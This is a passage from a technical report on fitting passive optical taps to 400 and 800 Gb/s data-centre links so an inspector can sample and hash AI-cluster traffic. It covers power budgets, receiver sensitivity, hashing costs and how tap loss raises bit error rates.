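The data sheet for an SR8 module, STORDIS's *400G QSFP-DD SR8 100m Transceiver* (2023), gives a power budget of only 1.9 dB. Profitap's tap may lose 4.2 dB. The module's transmitter may launch anything from −6 to 4 dBm, and its receiver works down to −7.9 dBm, so the budget depends heavily on the individual transmitter:

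Weakest permitted transmitter: −6 dBm − (−7.9 dBm) = 1.9 dB

A transmitter that happens to launch 0 dBm: 0 dBm − (−7.9 dBm) = 7.9 dB

Siemon's *High-Speed Optical Transceivers* gives a minimum budget of 2.0 dB for another SR8 module, calculated the same way. These minimums are guaranteed, so they have to cover the weakest module the maker ships, running at the highest permitted temperature and connected to an equally weak one. Few links combine all of these conditions. Welch told the IEEE 802.3 engineers that optics have "long tails", so makers often need considerable margin to cover the worst cases.

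However, the next batch may not match a typical figure. And if a maker keeps its best single-mode modules for the 2 km version, the ones it sells for 500 m will have less margin, on average, than the production line as a whole.

### Corning's test of 400 Gb/s modules

The most direct evidence comes from Corning, which makes taps. In a February 2024 white paper, its engineers describe sending signals from several types of 400 Gb/s single-mode transceiver through a 50/50 tap and fiber half as long as each transceiver's rated reach. They then weakened the signal with a variable attenuator until the link failed, which they defined as a pre-FEC bit error rate above 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, the limit for these links.

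All 13 links passed. The table follows Corning's five groups of results. The last column shows the total loss each link could tolerate, which is the loss plus the margin.

| Group | Links | Loss with the tap | Margin left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.47–5.59 dB | 7.15–7.81 dB | 11.6–13.4 dB |
| 2 | 4 | 4.02–4.22 dB | 7.20–7.95 dB | 11.3–12.2 dB |
| 3 | 1 | 6.69 dB | 6.11 dB | 12.8 dB |
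| 4 | 4 | 5.66–5.79 dB | 4.30–9.11 dB | 10.0–14.9 dB |
| 5 | 1 | 6.95 dB | 5.09 dB | 12.0 dB |

Even the worst link had 4.3 dB left after the tap. With a 90/10 tap it would have had almost 7 dB.

It is unclear which modules these figures describe. Corning tested DR4 and FR4 modules and parallel types with reaches of 2 and 10 km, but all five groups are headed "DR4 Optics" at 250 m, probably by mistake. A 250 m fiber loses only 0.1 dB, too little to explain why some links lost nearly 3 dB more than others. Groups 3 and 5 may be the 10 km type, since a fiber half that long would lose about 2 dB. The longer-reach modules have larger budgets by design, so their results are of little use for judging DR4.

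The four links in Group 4 each used a different vendor's modules and had almost the same loss, yet their margins differed by 4.8 dB. The choice of vendor affected margin more than the loss from a 50/50 tap would.

Corning also calculates that a DR4 link has 9.9 dB of optical power available. This overstates what a buyer can count on, because it starts from the strongest transmitter that IEEE permits:

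Strongest transmitter: 4.0 dBm − (−5.9 dBm) = 9.9 dB

Weakest transmitter: −2.9 dBm − (−5.9 dBm) = 3.0 dB

Corning reports that one DR4 receiver in the test had zero bit errors at −11.0 dBm, 5.1 dB below the standard's minimum. PAM4 links nearly always have some errors before correction, so Corning presumably means zero errors after correction. The power reading may be inaccurate, because it is at least 2 dB below the lowest power that any receiver in a larger set of DR4 measurements could handle.

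### Other measurements on single-mode links

The larger set comes from FS's *Transceiver Performance Test Report*, which covers 11 DR4 modules measured at 0, 25 and 70 °C and at three supply voltages. FS sells transceivers, so it is not a neutral tester either.

| Measurement | FS's limit | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch power (OMA) | At least −0.8 dBm | 0.99 dBm | 3.57 dBm |
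| Signal penalty (TDECQ) | At most 3.4 dB | 2.17 dB | 0.65 dB |
| Weakest readable signal (OMA) | At most −5.3 dBm | −6.22 dBm | −8.31 dBm |

The weakest transmitter and the worst receiver are 7.2 dB apart. That may be slightly generous, because a real signal is less clean than a perfect one and the receiver needs more light to read it. FS also subtracted each transmitter's TDECQ from its launch power, and the lowest result was −0.19 dBm. Using that figure gives a more cautious estimate:

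−0.19 dBm − (−6.22 dBm) = 6.0 dB

The same calculation with the guaranteed limits gives 3.1 dB, so the worst pairing in FS's sample had about twice the guaranteed margin. At a received power of −5 dBm, the highest error rate FS recorded was 2 × 10⁻⁵, less than a tenth of the limit.

These results may not apply to the modules in a given cluster. NVIDIA, for example, rates one of its 400 Gb/s DR4 modules for 100 m and two patch panels instead of the standard's 500 m. The shorter fiber would reduce loss by less than 0.2 dB, but a module rated for a shorter distance may have less power to spare.

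Optical circuit switches, like taps, add loss that they cannot make up for, because they steer light from one fiber to another without converting it to electricity. According to Gazettabyte's *Lumentum's optical circuit switch for AI data centres*, Lumentum specifies a loss of 3 dB for its switch and considers that acceptable for off-the-shelf FR4, DR4 and DR8 modules. The typical loss is about 1.5 dB when the switch is new. A 3 dB loss would use up the entire channel limit of a DR link, leaving nothing for connectors or fiber, so Lumentum also seems to be relying on modules that perform better than their specifications.

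Liu (2023) reports error rates for about 6,144 receiving ports in one pod of Google's TPU v4 chips. The light reaching these ports passes through optical switches that typically add less than 2 dB of loss. Every port met the error limit, with error rates roughly a hundred times lower than allowed. However, Google designed these transceivers for the extra loss. They have an additional layer of error correction, which let the receiver work with 1.6 dB less light in one laboratory test, and signal processing that removes interference from reflections. A large network can therefore tolerate added passive loss if its designers plan for it, but it is less certain that a network of ordinary modules would do as well.

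### Multimode links

There is less evidence for multimode transceivers. In the same white paper, Corning reports a test of three 100 Gb/s BiDi transceivers. These send a 50 Gb/s PAM4 signal in each direction along each of two multimode fibers, at 850 and 910 nm. The link had 50 m of OM4 fiber and a 50/50 tap, with a total loss of 4 dB. In 12 measurements, the engineers could add between 4.7 and 6.3 dB of loss before the error rate, presumably after error correction, exceeded 10⁻¹². In the worst case, the link therefore tolerated a total loss of 8.7 dB.

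This is encouraging but not conclusive for the older 400 Gb/s SR8, which also has 50 Gb/s PAM4 lanes at 850 nm. All three transceivers shared one design, which was not SR8, and an SR8 link depends on the weakest of its eight lanes.

The test is even less informative about 100 Gb/s lanes, which need about 1.5 dB more light at the receiver and push the VCSEL close to its maximum speed. In *Summary of Technical Feasibility Demonstrated for 100m OM4 MMF Links*, Murty and Bhatt (2020) report that the laser is the main limit over 50 m of OM4, where the fiber adds only a small penalty, but that the fiber penalty becomes significant over 80 to 100 m. A 50 m test would not show that larger penalty. Their 100 m signals stayed within the proposed TDECQ limit of 4.5 dB at 75 °C, but they warned that manufacturers would need more margin for volume production.

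Ghiasi (2021) measured transmitters for the same standard and found margin below the limit. He allocated that margin to variation between lasers, transmitter settings, manufacturing, temperature and aging. A tap on a multimode link would use some of the same margin.

No one seems to have published a loss margin measured with a tap in place for SR4, either kind of SR8, or 800 Gb/s DR8, although DR8's lanes closely resemble those of DR4. An inspector who wanted to tap multimode links would have to commission tests of SR4 and SR8.

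### Heat and age

A margin measured on a new module in a cool laboratory will shrink in service. FS's DR4 figures cover temperatures up to 70 °C, so they are more useful here than Corning's, for which the white paper gives no temperature.

Cisco's *The Critical Role of High-Quality Optics in AI Networks* (2025) warns that temperature shifts can reduce link margin and that hotter transceivers fail more often. It puts the power of an AI rack at 50 to 100 kW and notes that operators often mount switches with their transceivers in the hot exhaust air. Cisco has an interest in giving this warning because the paper promotes its own premium modules.

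In *Impact of SNR thresholds on BER for Coherent and Non-Coherent transceivers*, Stein and Weible (2025) describe tests of modules for the vendor Flexoptix. Their device list includes 400 Gb/s DR4 and 800 Gb/s DR8. They conclude that the error rate of ordinary modules, which detect only the brightness of the light, depends on temperature and fiber length. A module loses the signal at a temperature only slightly above the one that triggers its high alarm. After they took the cooler off one 100 Gb/s module and later put it back, the module recovered, but its error rate was ten times higher than before.

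Transceivers appear to age slowly in normal use. The best data come from *RAIL* (Zhuo, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2017), which monitored more than 300,000 optical links in a large cloud provider's data centers from November 2015 to August 2016. Over those ten months, launch power changed by no more than 0.2 dB in 96.7 percent of the transceivers. But ten months is only part of a module's life, and the links were slower and the racks cooler than in a modern AI cluster.

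Stress tests suggest how much drift manufacturers consider acceptable. FS ran 11 of its 100 Gb/s SR4 modules for 2,000 hours at 85 °C and 85 percent humidity. A module passed if its launch power and receiver sensitivity each changed by no more than 1 dB. All 11 passed. Under that rule, though, a link could lose up to 2 dB of margin, more than twice what a 90/10 tap takes, with both modules still passing.

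### One link and thousands of links

These figures allow a rough estimate of the margin on a single DR4 link. If the modules are as weak as the worst in FS's sample, 6.0 dB is available, and the fiber and connectors in a 500 m link with two patch panels use 1.6 dB of it. The last column subtracts another 2 dB for aging. That allowance comes from the pass rule for FS's SR4 modules, because no measured figure for DR4 seems to exist.

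| Split ratio | Tap loss | Margin when new | Margin after 2 dB of aging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.31 dB | 1.1 dB | −0.9 dB |
| 70/30 | 1.85 dB | 2.6 dB | 0.6 dB |
| 80/20 | 1.27 dB | 3.2 dB | 1.2 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.76 dB | 3.7 dB | 1.7 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.52 dB | 3.9 dB | 1.9 dB |

A 50/50 tap works on this link at first but might fail years later, which is a reasonable risk for a company that monitors a few links and can replace a module when errors appear. A 90/10 or 95/5 tap leaves the link some margin even in the pessimistic case, so an inspector who has measured several decibels of spare margin on a particular DR4 link can be fairly confident about adding one.

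Thirteen passes in Corning's test are too few to justify the same confidence about thousands of links. Even if one link in five failed, 13 in a row would still pass about 5 percent of the time. The size of the margins is more reassuring than the number of passes, but the laboratory links were clean, and dirt is the main cause of weak links.

In the fleet Zhuo and colleagues studied, received power was at least 5 dB above the required level for 99 percent of the transceivers, and 99.9 percent met the requirement. Most links lost almost no light, but 0.44 percent of the multimode links lost more than 5 dB. The high loss usually affected only one direction, so long fibers and extra connectors were unlikely causes, since they would weaken both. Zhuo and colleagues confirmed from hundreds of repair records that the main causes were dirty connectors and damaged fiber. The weak links were scattered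 at random through the data centers, so an inspector could not avoid them by skipping certain switches.

At those rates, a pod with 512 links and 1,024 transceivers would have about ten receivers with less than 5 dB to spare and one already below the required level. The numbers for a 400 or 800 Gb/s cluster could be higher, because the monitored links ran at 10 to 100 Gb/s, while PAM4 needs more light and parallel links have more fibers that can get dirty.

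Weak lanes can also go unnoticed. In a case from NetAlly's *Seeing Past the Light*, oil on one fiber of a 100 Gb/s SR4 link left that lane 3.2 dB below its neighbors. Error correction fixed every error, so the link stayed up and the switch reported no faults. But the lane's pre-FEC error rate was 4 × 10⁻⁵, just inside the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for links of that generation. Even a 95/5 tap might have pushed the error rate over the limit, and the host would probably have blamed the tap.

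The host would therefore have to check every lane before the installation and clean or replace the weak ones. Transceivers report their own received power, but FS's specification allows an error of 3 dB in that reading, and the readings in its tests were off by up to 1.3 dB. Such readings are too inaccurate to show whether a lane has 0.76 dB of margin. Comparing a lane's reading with those of its neighbors, or with its own earlier readings, is more reliable, and each lane's pre-FEC error rate is a more direct guide.

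An inspector and a host could also repeat Corning's experiment on the cluster itself. They would pick links at random, add an attenuator with the tap's loss plus an agreed reserve, and count how many links exceed the error limit. If 300 links all passed, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one link in 100 would fail. In a cluster with 10,000 links, nearly 100 could still fail, so they would still need the check on every lane, though the sample could help them choose a split ratio.

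## Receiving the light on the monitor side

A 90/10 or 95/5 tap suits the host because it diverts little light, but the inspector has to read 100 Gb/s per lane from a tenth or a twentieth of the signal. Ordinary transceivers can rarely do this. More sensitive receivers exist, but they leave less margin than Cankaya suggests.

### The light that reaches the inspector

Cankaya assumes that a typical DR4 transmitter launches an OMA of 0 to 3 dBm on each lane. The 11 modules FS tested launched 1.0 to 3.6 dBm, so the assumption looks realistic, if slightly cautious. Subtracting the monitor-leg loss of a spliced tap gives:

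0 dBm transmitter, 90/10: 0 − 10.30 = −10.3 dBm

0 dBm transmitter, 95/5: 0 − 13.31 = −13.3 dBm

3 dBm transmitter, 90/10: 3 − 10.30 = −7.3 dBm

3 dBm transmitter, 95/5: 3 − 13.31 = −10.3 dBm

The weakest transmitter that Welch's limits permit has an OMA of −0.8 dBm. It delivers −11.1 dBm through a 90/10 tap and −14.1 dBm through a 95/5 tap.

All these figures are for a tap right next to the transmitter. A link has a transmitter at each end, so a tap close to one is far from the other. Suppose the tap on a 500 m link sits between the server and its nearest patch panel. Light from the server reaches the splitters with almost no loss. Light from the switch first loses 0.7 dB in two patch panels and 0.2 dB in 500 m of fiber, so the inspector receives 0.9 dB less of it.

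The gap can be wider on a link that uses its full 3.0 dB channel allowance. The live leg of a 90/10 tap takes 0.76 dB of that, and the other 2.24 dB could all lie between the far transmitter and the tap. For a 95/5 tap the figure is 2.48 dB. If the far transmitter is also the weakest permitted, the inspector receives:

90/10: −0.8 − 2.24 − 10.30 = −13.3 dBm

95/5: −0.8 − 2.48 − 13.31 = −16.6 dBm, or about 0.02 mW

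Moving the tap along the link doesn't change how much light reaches the host, because light in each direction still crosses every component, but it does change how much reaches the monitor from each direction. The inspector has to choose a receiver for the weaker direction. In Siemon's multimode 70/30 example, the loss to the monitor is 7.0 dB from the far device and, using the same component losses, about 6.3 dB from the near one. A tap in the middle of the link would even out the two directions. Putting each direction's splitters beside its own transmitter would give the inspector the most light from both, but the monitor fibers would then start in two places.

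### Ordinary and dedicated receivers

In a receiver, a photodiode turns light into a small current and an amplifier chip turns the current into a voltage. The chip adds noise, which limits how weak a signal the receiver can read.

Welch's limits require a standard DR receiver to read a fairly clean signal at −3.9 dBm. Behind a 90/10 tap, the signal from even a 3 dBm transmitter is 3.4 dB weaker than that. Real modules are more sensitive, and the best of those FS tested could read −8.3 dBm. An inspector who selected such modules could read strong transmitters through a 90/10 tap with about 1 dB to spare, but could not read average transmitters.

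A dedicated receiver doesn't have to share a small plug-in module with a laser. Cankaya cites a four-channel receiver by Chen and colleagues (2024) that works with as little as −9.7 dBm of light at 56 gigabaud (GBd, billions of symbols per second). It uses equalization, filtering that undoes some of the blurring between adjacent symbols. Cankaya estimates that a receiver without equalization would need 3 to 4 dB more light. That fits *A 106-Gb/s PAM-4 Silicon Optical Receiver*, which reports −5 dBm at 53 GBd without equalization, although the two receivers also differ in other ways.

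Cankaya's note incorrectly describes 56 GBd as 400G per lane and 112 GBd as 800G per lane, which makes current links look harder to read than they are. At two bits per symbol, a 56 GBd lane carries about 100 Gb/s of data and a 112 GBd lane carries about 200 Gb/s. The −9.7 dBm figure therefore applies to the lanes of an 800 Gb/s DR8 port as well as to DR4.

Cankaya gives a figure of −4.8 dBm for 112 GBd, which is relevant to the next generation of links, with 200 Gb/s lanes. The figure comes from Declercq, Moeneclaey and colleagues (2025), in *A 64-GHz Optical Receiver for 128-GBd Links*. They connected an amplifier chip to a germanium photodiode, used a 10-tap equalizer, and counted errors as they dimmed the light. At 106.25 GBd, twice the symbol rate of a DR4 lane, the receiver needed −5.3 dBm.

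Those powers are for light inside the photonic chip. The coupler that brings light in from the fiber loses about 3 dB, so at the fiber the receiver needs closer to −1.8 dBm at 112 GBd. If 200 Gb/s transmitters launch no more light than DR4 transmitters do, a 90/10 tap delivers −7.3 dBm at best. That is 5.5 dB too little with this coupler, and would still be 2.5 dB too little with a lossless one. The experiment also used light at 1550 nm instead of 1310 nm, so the result would not carry over exactly.

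Sensitivity at 100 Gb/s per lane may improve further. Declercq and colleagues cite a 2023 amplifier chip for 100 Gb/s PAM4 with a sensitivity of −14 dBm. Published sensitivities are hard to compare, though, because they depend on the equalizer, the error limit and where engineers measure the light.

### Avalanche photodiodes

An avalanche photodiode (APD) multiplies the current internally, before the amplifier chip adds noise. Cankaya puts the benefit at 5 to 8 dB and cites a 400 Gb/s transceiver for long links that can read signals as weak as −12.1 dBm per lane. The maker has since discontinued that module, according to Smartoptics' *QSFP-DD 400G-ER4L SM 13xxnm 30km 15.5dB CMIS4.0 (EOL)*. The data sheet for its 40 km replacement, Smartoptics' *QSFP-DD 400GBASE-ER4, CMIS4.0* (2025), lists −14.0 dBm at the usual pre-FEC error limit.

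The table shows how much light each receiver would have to spare. A negative number means that the signal is too weak.

| Transmitter | Split ratio | Power received | Standard DR (−3.9 dBm) | Dedicated (−9.7 dBm) | 30 km module (−12.1 dBm) | 40 km module (−14.0 dBm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dBm, near | 90/10 | −7.3 dBm | −3.4 dB | 2.4 dB | 4.8 dB | 6.7 dB |
| 0 dBm, near | 90/10 | −10.3 dBm | −6.4 dB | −0.6 dB | 1.8 dB | 3.7 dB |
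| Weakest, near | 90/10 | −11.1 dBm | −7.2 dB | −1.4 dB | 1.0 dB | 2.9 dB |
| Weakest, far | 90/10 | −13.3 dBm | −9.4 dB | −3.6 dB | −1.2 dB | 0.7 dB |
| 3 dBm, near | 95/5 | −10.3 dBm | −6.4 dB | −0.6 dB | 1.8 dB | 3.7 dB |
| 0 dBm, near | 95/5 | −13.3 dBm | −9.4 dB | −3.6 dB | −1.2 dB | 0.7 dB |
| Weakest, near | 95/5 | −14.1 dBm | −10.2 dB | −4.4 dB | −2.0 dB | −0.1 dB |
| Weakest, far | 95/5 | −16.6 dBm | −12.7 dB | −6.9 dB | −4.5 dB | −2.6 dB |

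Cankaya reports a margin of −0.3 to 2.7 dB for a dedicated receiver behind a 90/10 tap. The margins in the table are 0.3 dB lower because they include the splitter's excess loss and the splice losses. Only the 40 km module is sensitive enough for every 90/10 case. Cankaya also calls APD receivers feasible at 95/5, but with a sensitivity of −12.1 dBm they work only if the transmitter power is well above 0 dBm. The 95/5 split, which Cankaya prefers for the host's sake, is therefore a poor choice for the inspector unless the transmitters are strong or the receiver is exceptionally sensitive.

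An inspector couldn't plug DR4 monitor fibers directly into one of these long-reach modules. The 40 km module receives four wavelengths on one fiber, each within a window about 1 nm wide. DR4 sends its four lanes on separate fibers, and each laser's wavelength may be anywhere between 1304.5 and 1317.5 nm. The inspector would need the same kind of photodiode and amplifier in a different package. Cankaya notes that the chipmaker MACOM already sells an APD for 56 GBd signals.

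Sensitive receivers also overload easily. The 40 km module accepts at most −3.4 dBm per lane. The strongest permitted DR transmitter has an average power of 4 dBm. It delivers −6.3 dBm through a 90/10 tap, which is within the module's limit, but −1.5 dBm through a 70/30 tap, which exceeds it.

### Optical amplifiers

The monitor can also amplify the light before it reaches the photodiode. The erbium amplifiers common on long-distance lines work near 1550 nm, so a DR4 monitor needs a different kind. A semiconductor optical amplifier is a small chip that amplifies light when a current runs through it. A bismuth-doped fiber amplifier uses a length of specially made fiber powered by a second laser. Cankaya treats the bismuth type as a fallback because it is larger and costs more than an APD.

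Amplifiers add noise and also amplify any noise that arrives with the signal. A receiver can therefore get plenty of light and still misread the signal. Cankaya lists the noise after amplification as an open question for these links and considers amplification unavoidable for 200 Gb/s lanes.

### Why 850 nm is harder

Multimode links at 850 nm have no suitable amplifier, and their receivers are also less sensitive. A milliwatt of light at 850 nm contains about 35 percent fewer photons than a milliwatt at 1310 nm, so it produces less current. The wide fiber core also requires a larger photodiode, which is slower or noisier at the same symbol rate.

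Hi-Optel's *400G QSFP-DD SR4 Transceiver* lists a sensitivity of −4.4 dBm per lane. Cankaya expects a dedicated 850 nm receiver to gain only 1 to 2 dB over a standard one, so −6.4 dBm is an optimistic target. If a transmitter delivers 3.5 dBm, the most that Hi-Optel's receiver accepts, and the tap loses as little light as the spliced single-mode type, the inspector receives −6.8 dBm from a 90/10 tap and −9.8 dBm from a 95/5 tap. Both are too weak to meet even that target. Lanes at 50 Gb/s are somewhat easier, and Juniper Networks lists −6.6 dBm for a multimode module of that speed, but the light from a 0 dBm transmitter behind a 90/10 tap would still be 3.7 dB too weak.

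Diverting more light does not solve the problem. The inspector would need about a quarter of the light to receive −6.4 dBm from a 0 dBm transmitter. The live leg would then lose about 1.5 dB, but a patched multimode link has at most 1.05 dB available.

The remaining option is to replace the multimode transceivers and fiber on one tier of the network. Cankaya estimates that doing this as a retrofit costs about 1 percent of the data center's total cost. At the note's component prices, the 512 DR4 transceivers needed for one tier of a 256-GPU pod would cost roughly $230,000 at $450 each, or 1.9 percent of a $12 million pod. Buying them as 256 twin-port modules at $585 each would reduce that to about $150,000, or 1.2 percent. Neither figure includes new fiber or installation labor.

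### Why the copy must be free of errors

The inspector may want to keep only hashes of the captured traffic. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one bit changes the hash completely. A single error on the monitor leg would therefore produce a hash that does not match the host's records, and the inspector could not tell from the hash alone whether the mismatch came from a receiver error or from the host sending different data.

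Raw PAM4 data is far too error-prone to hash. At the usual pre-FEC limit of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, a large packet of 9,000 bytes would contain about 17 wrong bits:

9,000 bytes × 8 bits × 0.00024 = 17.3 wrong bits

The inspector's receiver has to run error correction before hashing, so it must capture every lane of the link. The decoder can usually detect when a block has too many errors to repair. When it does, the recorder should mark a gap instead of hashing the damaged data, because a gap in a random sample is much less harmful than a false mismatch.

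Both sides also have to hash exactly the same bytes. Networking equipment adds headers that operators rarely store, so Cankaya suggests hashing only packet contents. Storing the headers as well would roughly triple the storage the inspector needs.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether a server can hash traffic as fast as a 400 Gb/s link delivers it, which is up to 50 gigabytes a second. On a 32-core server, two fast hash algorithms matched the incoming rate for packets of 1,500 bytes and larger. No algorithm kept up with a stream of 64-byte packets, which could reach 595 million a second. A network card with its own processor reached only about 162 Gb/s. The traffic came from a generator, not from a tap, so the tests don't show whether a weak optical copy would be clean enough to use.

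Amodo Design doubts that putting a server on every link would be acceptable when an inspector has to hash more than 10,000 links, and expects systems of that size to need custom or reprogrammable chips. Cankaya estimates that twelve hashing circuits, each running at about 34 Gb/s, would handle one 400 Gb/s stream and take up roughly 13 percent of a mid-range reprogrammable chip (an FPGA).

Hashes have another weakness for traffic on the compute network. The host cannot store everything the chips exchange, and a re-run of the same computation may differ in the last few bits, which changes the hash. Cankaya therefore suggests that the recorder could store the sampled tensors themselves. That would also make the inspector more tolerant of errors, since a wrong bit in a stored tensor spoils only one number and the rest can still be compared.

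### One recorder for 256 links

Baker and colleagues sketch a protocol in which every AI chip or server has its own tap, and each tap would need its own receiver and processor. In Cankaya's sampling scheme, the monitor fibers from all the links between pods run to one optical switch, which passes a randomly chosen link to a shared recorder. Any link could be observed, but the inspector buys receivers for only one.

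Cankaya's total of 204.8 Tb/s for a pod of 256 GPUs comes from 256 links, each carrying 400 Gb/s in each direction. The selected link carries 0.8 Tb/s, or 0.4 percent of the total. The proposed 0.01 percent sample, about 20 Gb/s on average, is one-fortieth of that link's capacity. The recorder would probably capture short bursts and discard the rest.

Cankaya's power calculations do not include the light lost in an optical switch. Lumentum's switch typically loses 1.5 dB, though a selector with one output may perform differently. With that loss, a 0 dBm transmitter and a 90/10 tap, a receiver that works down to −12.1 dBm would have a margin of only 0.3 dB, and one that works down to −14.0 dBm would have 2.2 dB. An amplifier after the switch could help, and the inspector would need one only for each fiber that the switch passes on, not for every fiber in the pod.

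When the inspector switches links, the power could change by several decibels, so the receiver has to adjust its gain and equalizer. It then has to find the alignment markers again before it can decode anything. The markers recur about every tenth of a millisecond, so finding them should take only a small fraction of the time if the inspector stays on each link for a second or so.

### What the sampling system would cost

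Cankaya estimates the cost for one pod at about $25,000:

- An optical switch that selects one of 256 inputs would cost $10,000 to $15,000. This is an extrapolation from a 64-port model that sells for about $5,000.
- An FPGA to timestamp and hash the sample would cost $5,000.
- Splices, receivers and other parts make up the rest. The splitters themselves are cheap by comparison.

Cankaya estimates a pod price of $12 million from xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion, including land and utilities, for 200,000 GPUs. The sampling system adds about 0.2 percent to that price.

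This estimate assumes the links are already single-mode and one fiber carries each link. The second assumption is wrong for DR4, which uses four fibers in each direction. Four of these switches, moving together, could select all the lanes in one direction. At $15,000 each, they would raise the total to about $70,000, or 0.6 percent of the pod's price. Covering both directions would take eight switches and bring the total to about $130,000, or 1.1 percent. A switch that moves several fibers at once might be cheaper. Cankaya's figure is more accurate for FR4, where one fiber carries all the data in one direction. The note lists the spreading of data over several fibers as unresolved.

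Cankaya estimates that the parts for monitoring the compute network would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data center's total cost. The low end is for links between pods, and the high end is for lower tiers, where the host may have to replace multimode transceivers or use powered taps. This range excludes the cameras, seals and enclosures that protect the taps, and presumably the labor of fitting thousands of splitters. For the storage network, where Cankaya proposes hashing all traffic instead of a sample, the estimate is 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

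Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. Installing one optical switch per 256-GPU pod would take about 58,600 switches for the world's current stock of AI chips, or about 234,000 if each pod needs four. According to LightCounting figures that Cankaya cites, manufacturers shipped about 10,000 optical switches in 2023 and may ship more than 50,000 in 2029. Most of these are probably larger switches that connect many inputs to many outputs, so manufacturers might be able to produce simple selectors faster.

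### The host's tap on the inspector's output

A recorder inside the data center could leak the host's secrets, and the host has little reason to trust a chip that the inspector supplied. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the host put its own passive splitter on the fiber that carries hashes to the inspector. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep the host from interfering with the inspector's copy. The host receives every bit the inspector receives, recomputes the hashes from its own data and checks that the two sets match. The inspector can then use a processor that only the inspector trusts.

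This tap is much easier to build than the ones on the compute network because hashes need little bandwidth. If the recorder keeps 20 Gb/s of traffic in 9,000-byte packets and sends a 128-bit hash for each packet, it outputs only about 35 Mb/s. A slow link with two light levels can carry that easily, and it has enough power for an even split, so neither side needs a special receiver.

A dishonest device could leak information through the order or timing of its messages even if the hashes match. To address this, Cankaya proposes sending the hashes in the order of the original traffic, in batches at fixed intervals.

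The host can check a hash only if it still has the data the hash was computed from. It could store all the traffic entering and leaving the building. For the compute network, it would need a copy of the same random sample, perhaps from an on-site store that both sides guard. It would be better to take that copy from the recorder's memory than to add another splitter to the monitor fibers, because the inspector needs all the light on those fibers.

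## How lost light becomes bit errors

A link rarely fails outright when a tap weakens its signal, because forward error correction (FEC) repairs the extra errors up to a point. If most of the errors come from receiver noise, the 0.76 dB loss from a spliced 90/10 tap can raise the pre-FEC bit error rate (BER) about a hundredfold. Many links can tolerate that increase. The risk is greatest on links whose errors come in bursts or whose connectors reflect light.

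### Why four levels need more light

A receiver reads a symbol by comparing the signal with thresholds halfway between neighboring levels, and it makes an error when noise pushes the signal across a threshold. On a two-level link, the noise has to cover half the OMA to do this. PAM4 fits three gaps into the same range, so the noise has to cover only a sixth of the OMA. With the same noise, PAM4 therefore needs three times the OMA for the same error rate:

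10 log₁₀(3) = 4.8 dB

Engineers who work with electrical signals often quote 9.5 dB for the same factor of three, because electrical power in the receiver rises with the square of the optical power.

PAM4 offsets part of this penalty by sending half as many symbols per second at the same data rate. The receiver can therefore filter out about half the noise power, which reduces the light it needs by roughly 1.5 dB. The net penalty is about 3.3 dB.

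### A model of the error rate

Suppose the noise follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The distance from a level to the nearest threshold, measured in standard deviations, is:

x = OMA ÷ 6σ

Q(x) is the probability that Gaussian noise exceeds x standard deviations in one direction. The top and bottom levels have one threshold each and the two middle levels have two, so the average is 1.5 and the chance of misreading a symbol is 1.5 Q(x). Transmitters assign bits to levels so that neighboring levels differ in only one bit. A misread symbol therefore usually means one wrong bit out of two:

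BER = 1.5 Q(x) ÷ 2 = 0.75 Q(x)

If most of the noise comes from the receiver's own electronics, σ stays the same when the light fades, and x falls in proportion to the received power. For a link with a BER of 10⁻⁸, x is 5.56. A loss of 1 dB leaves 79.4 percent of the light:

x = 5.56 × 0.794 = 4.42

BER = 0.75 × Q(4.42) = 4 × 10⁻⁶

| Added loss | x | BER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.56 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
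| 0.5 dB | 4.96 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 dB | 4.42 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 dB | 3.51 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

A 2 dB loss brings this link's bit error rate close to the standard's limit of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, and a 2.1 dB loss brings it to the limit. The next table shows the model's results for spliced taps on three links with different starting error rates.

| Split ratio | Tap loss | From 10⁻¹⁰ | From 10⁻⁸ | From 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
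| 95/5 | 0.52 dB | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90/10 | 0.76 dB | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 80/20 | 1.27 dB | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 70/30 | 1.85 dB | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50/50 | 3.31 dB | 1 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻² |

In the model, all three links exceed the limit with a 50/50 tap but stay well below it with a 90/10 tap.

### Where the model fails

Some noise grows and shrinks with the signal. A laser's brightness flickers slightly, for example, and a tap dims the flicker along with everything else. Such noise sets an upper limit on x that no amount of light can raise. If *x*ᵣ is the value that receiver noise alone would give and *x*ₗ is the limit set by the light's own noise, then:

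1/x² = 1/*x*ᵣ² + 1/*x*ₗ²

Another link might also have a BER of 10⁻⁸ but an *x*ₗ of 5.8, so that most of its noise arrives with the light. A 90/10 tap would raise its BER only to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and a 50/50 tap to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. On a link with the same starting BER but only receiver noise, the 50/50 tap would give 4 × 10⁻³. The starting BER alone therefore does not show how much a tap will raise the BER.

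Many healthy links are probably closer to this second case. The worst link in Corning's test of 400 Gb/s modules could lose another 4.3 dB before its BER passed 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. If receiver noise were the only source of errors, such a link would have a BER of about 10⁻²⁰, or one wrong bit per lane every 20 years. Real PAM4 links have errors far more often, so something besides receiver noise must be causing them.

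A switch's error count can also include errors from the short electrical path between the switch chip and the transceiver, and a tap does not affect these errors.

A host can test a particular link by adding a small, known loss and reading the BER again. If 0.5 dB multiplies the errors by about 30, receiver noise dominates and the model should predict a tap's effect well. If the BER hardly changes, the link has more optical margin than its error rate suggests.

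### What error correction can repair

RS(544,514), the Reed-Solomon code on 400 and 800 Gb/s Ethernet, repairs up to 15 wrong symbols per codeword. If bit errors are independent, the chance that one of these 10-bit FEC symbols is wrong is:

p = 1 − (1 − BER)¹⁰, or about 10 × BER

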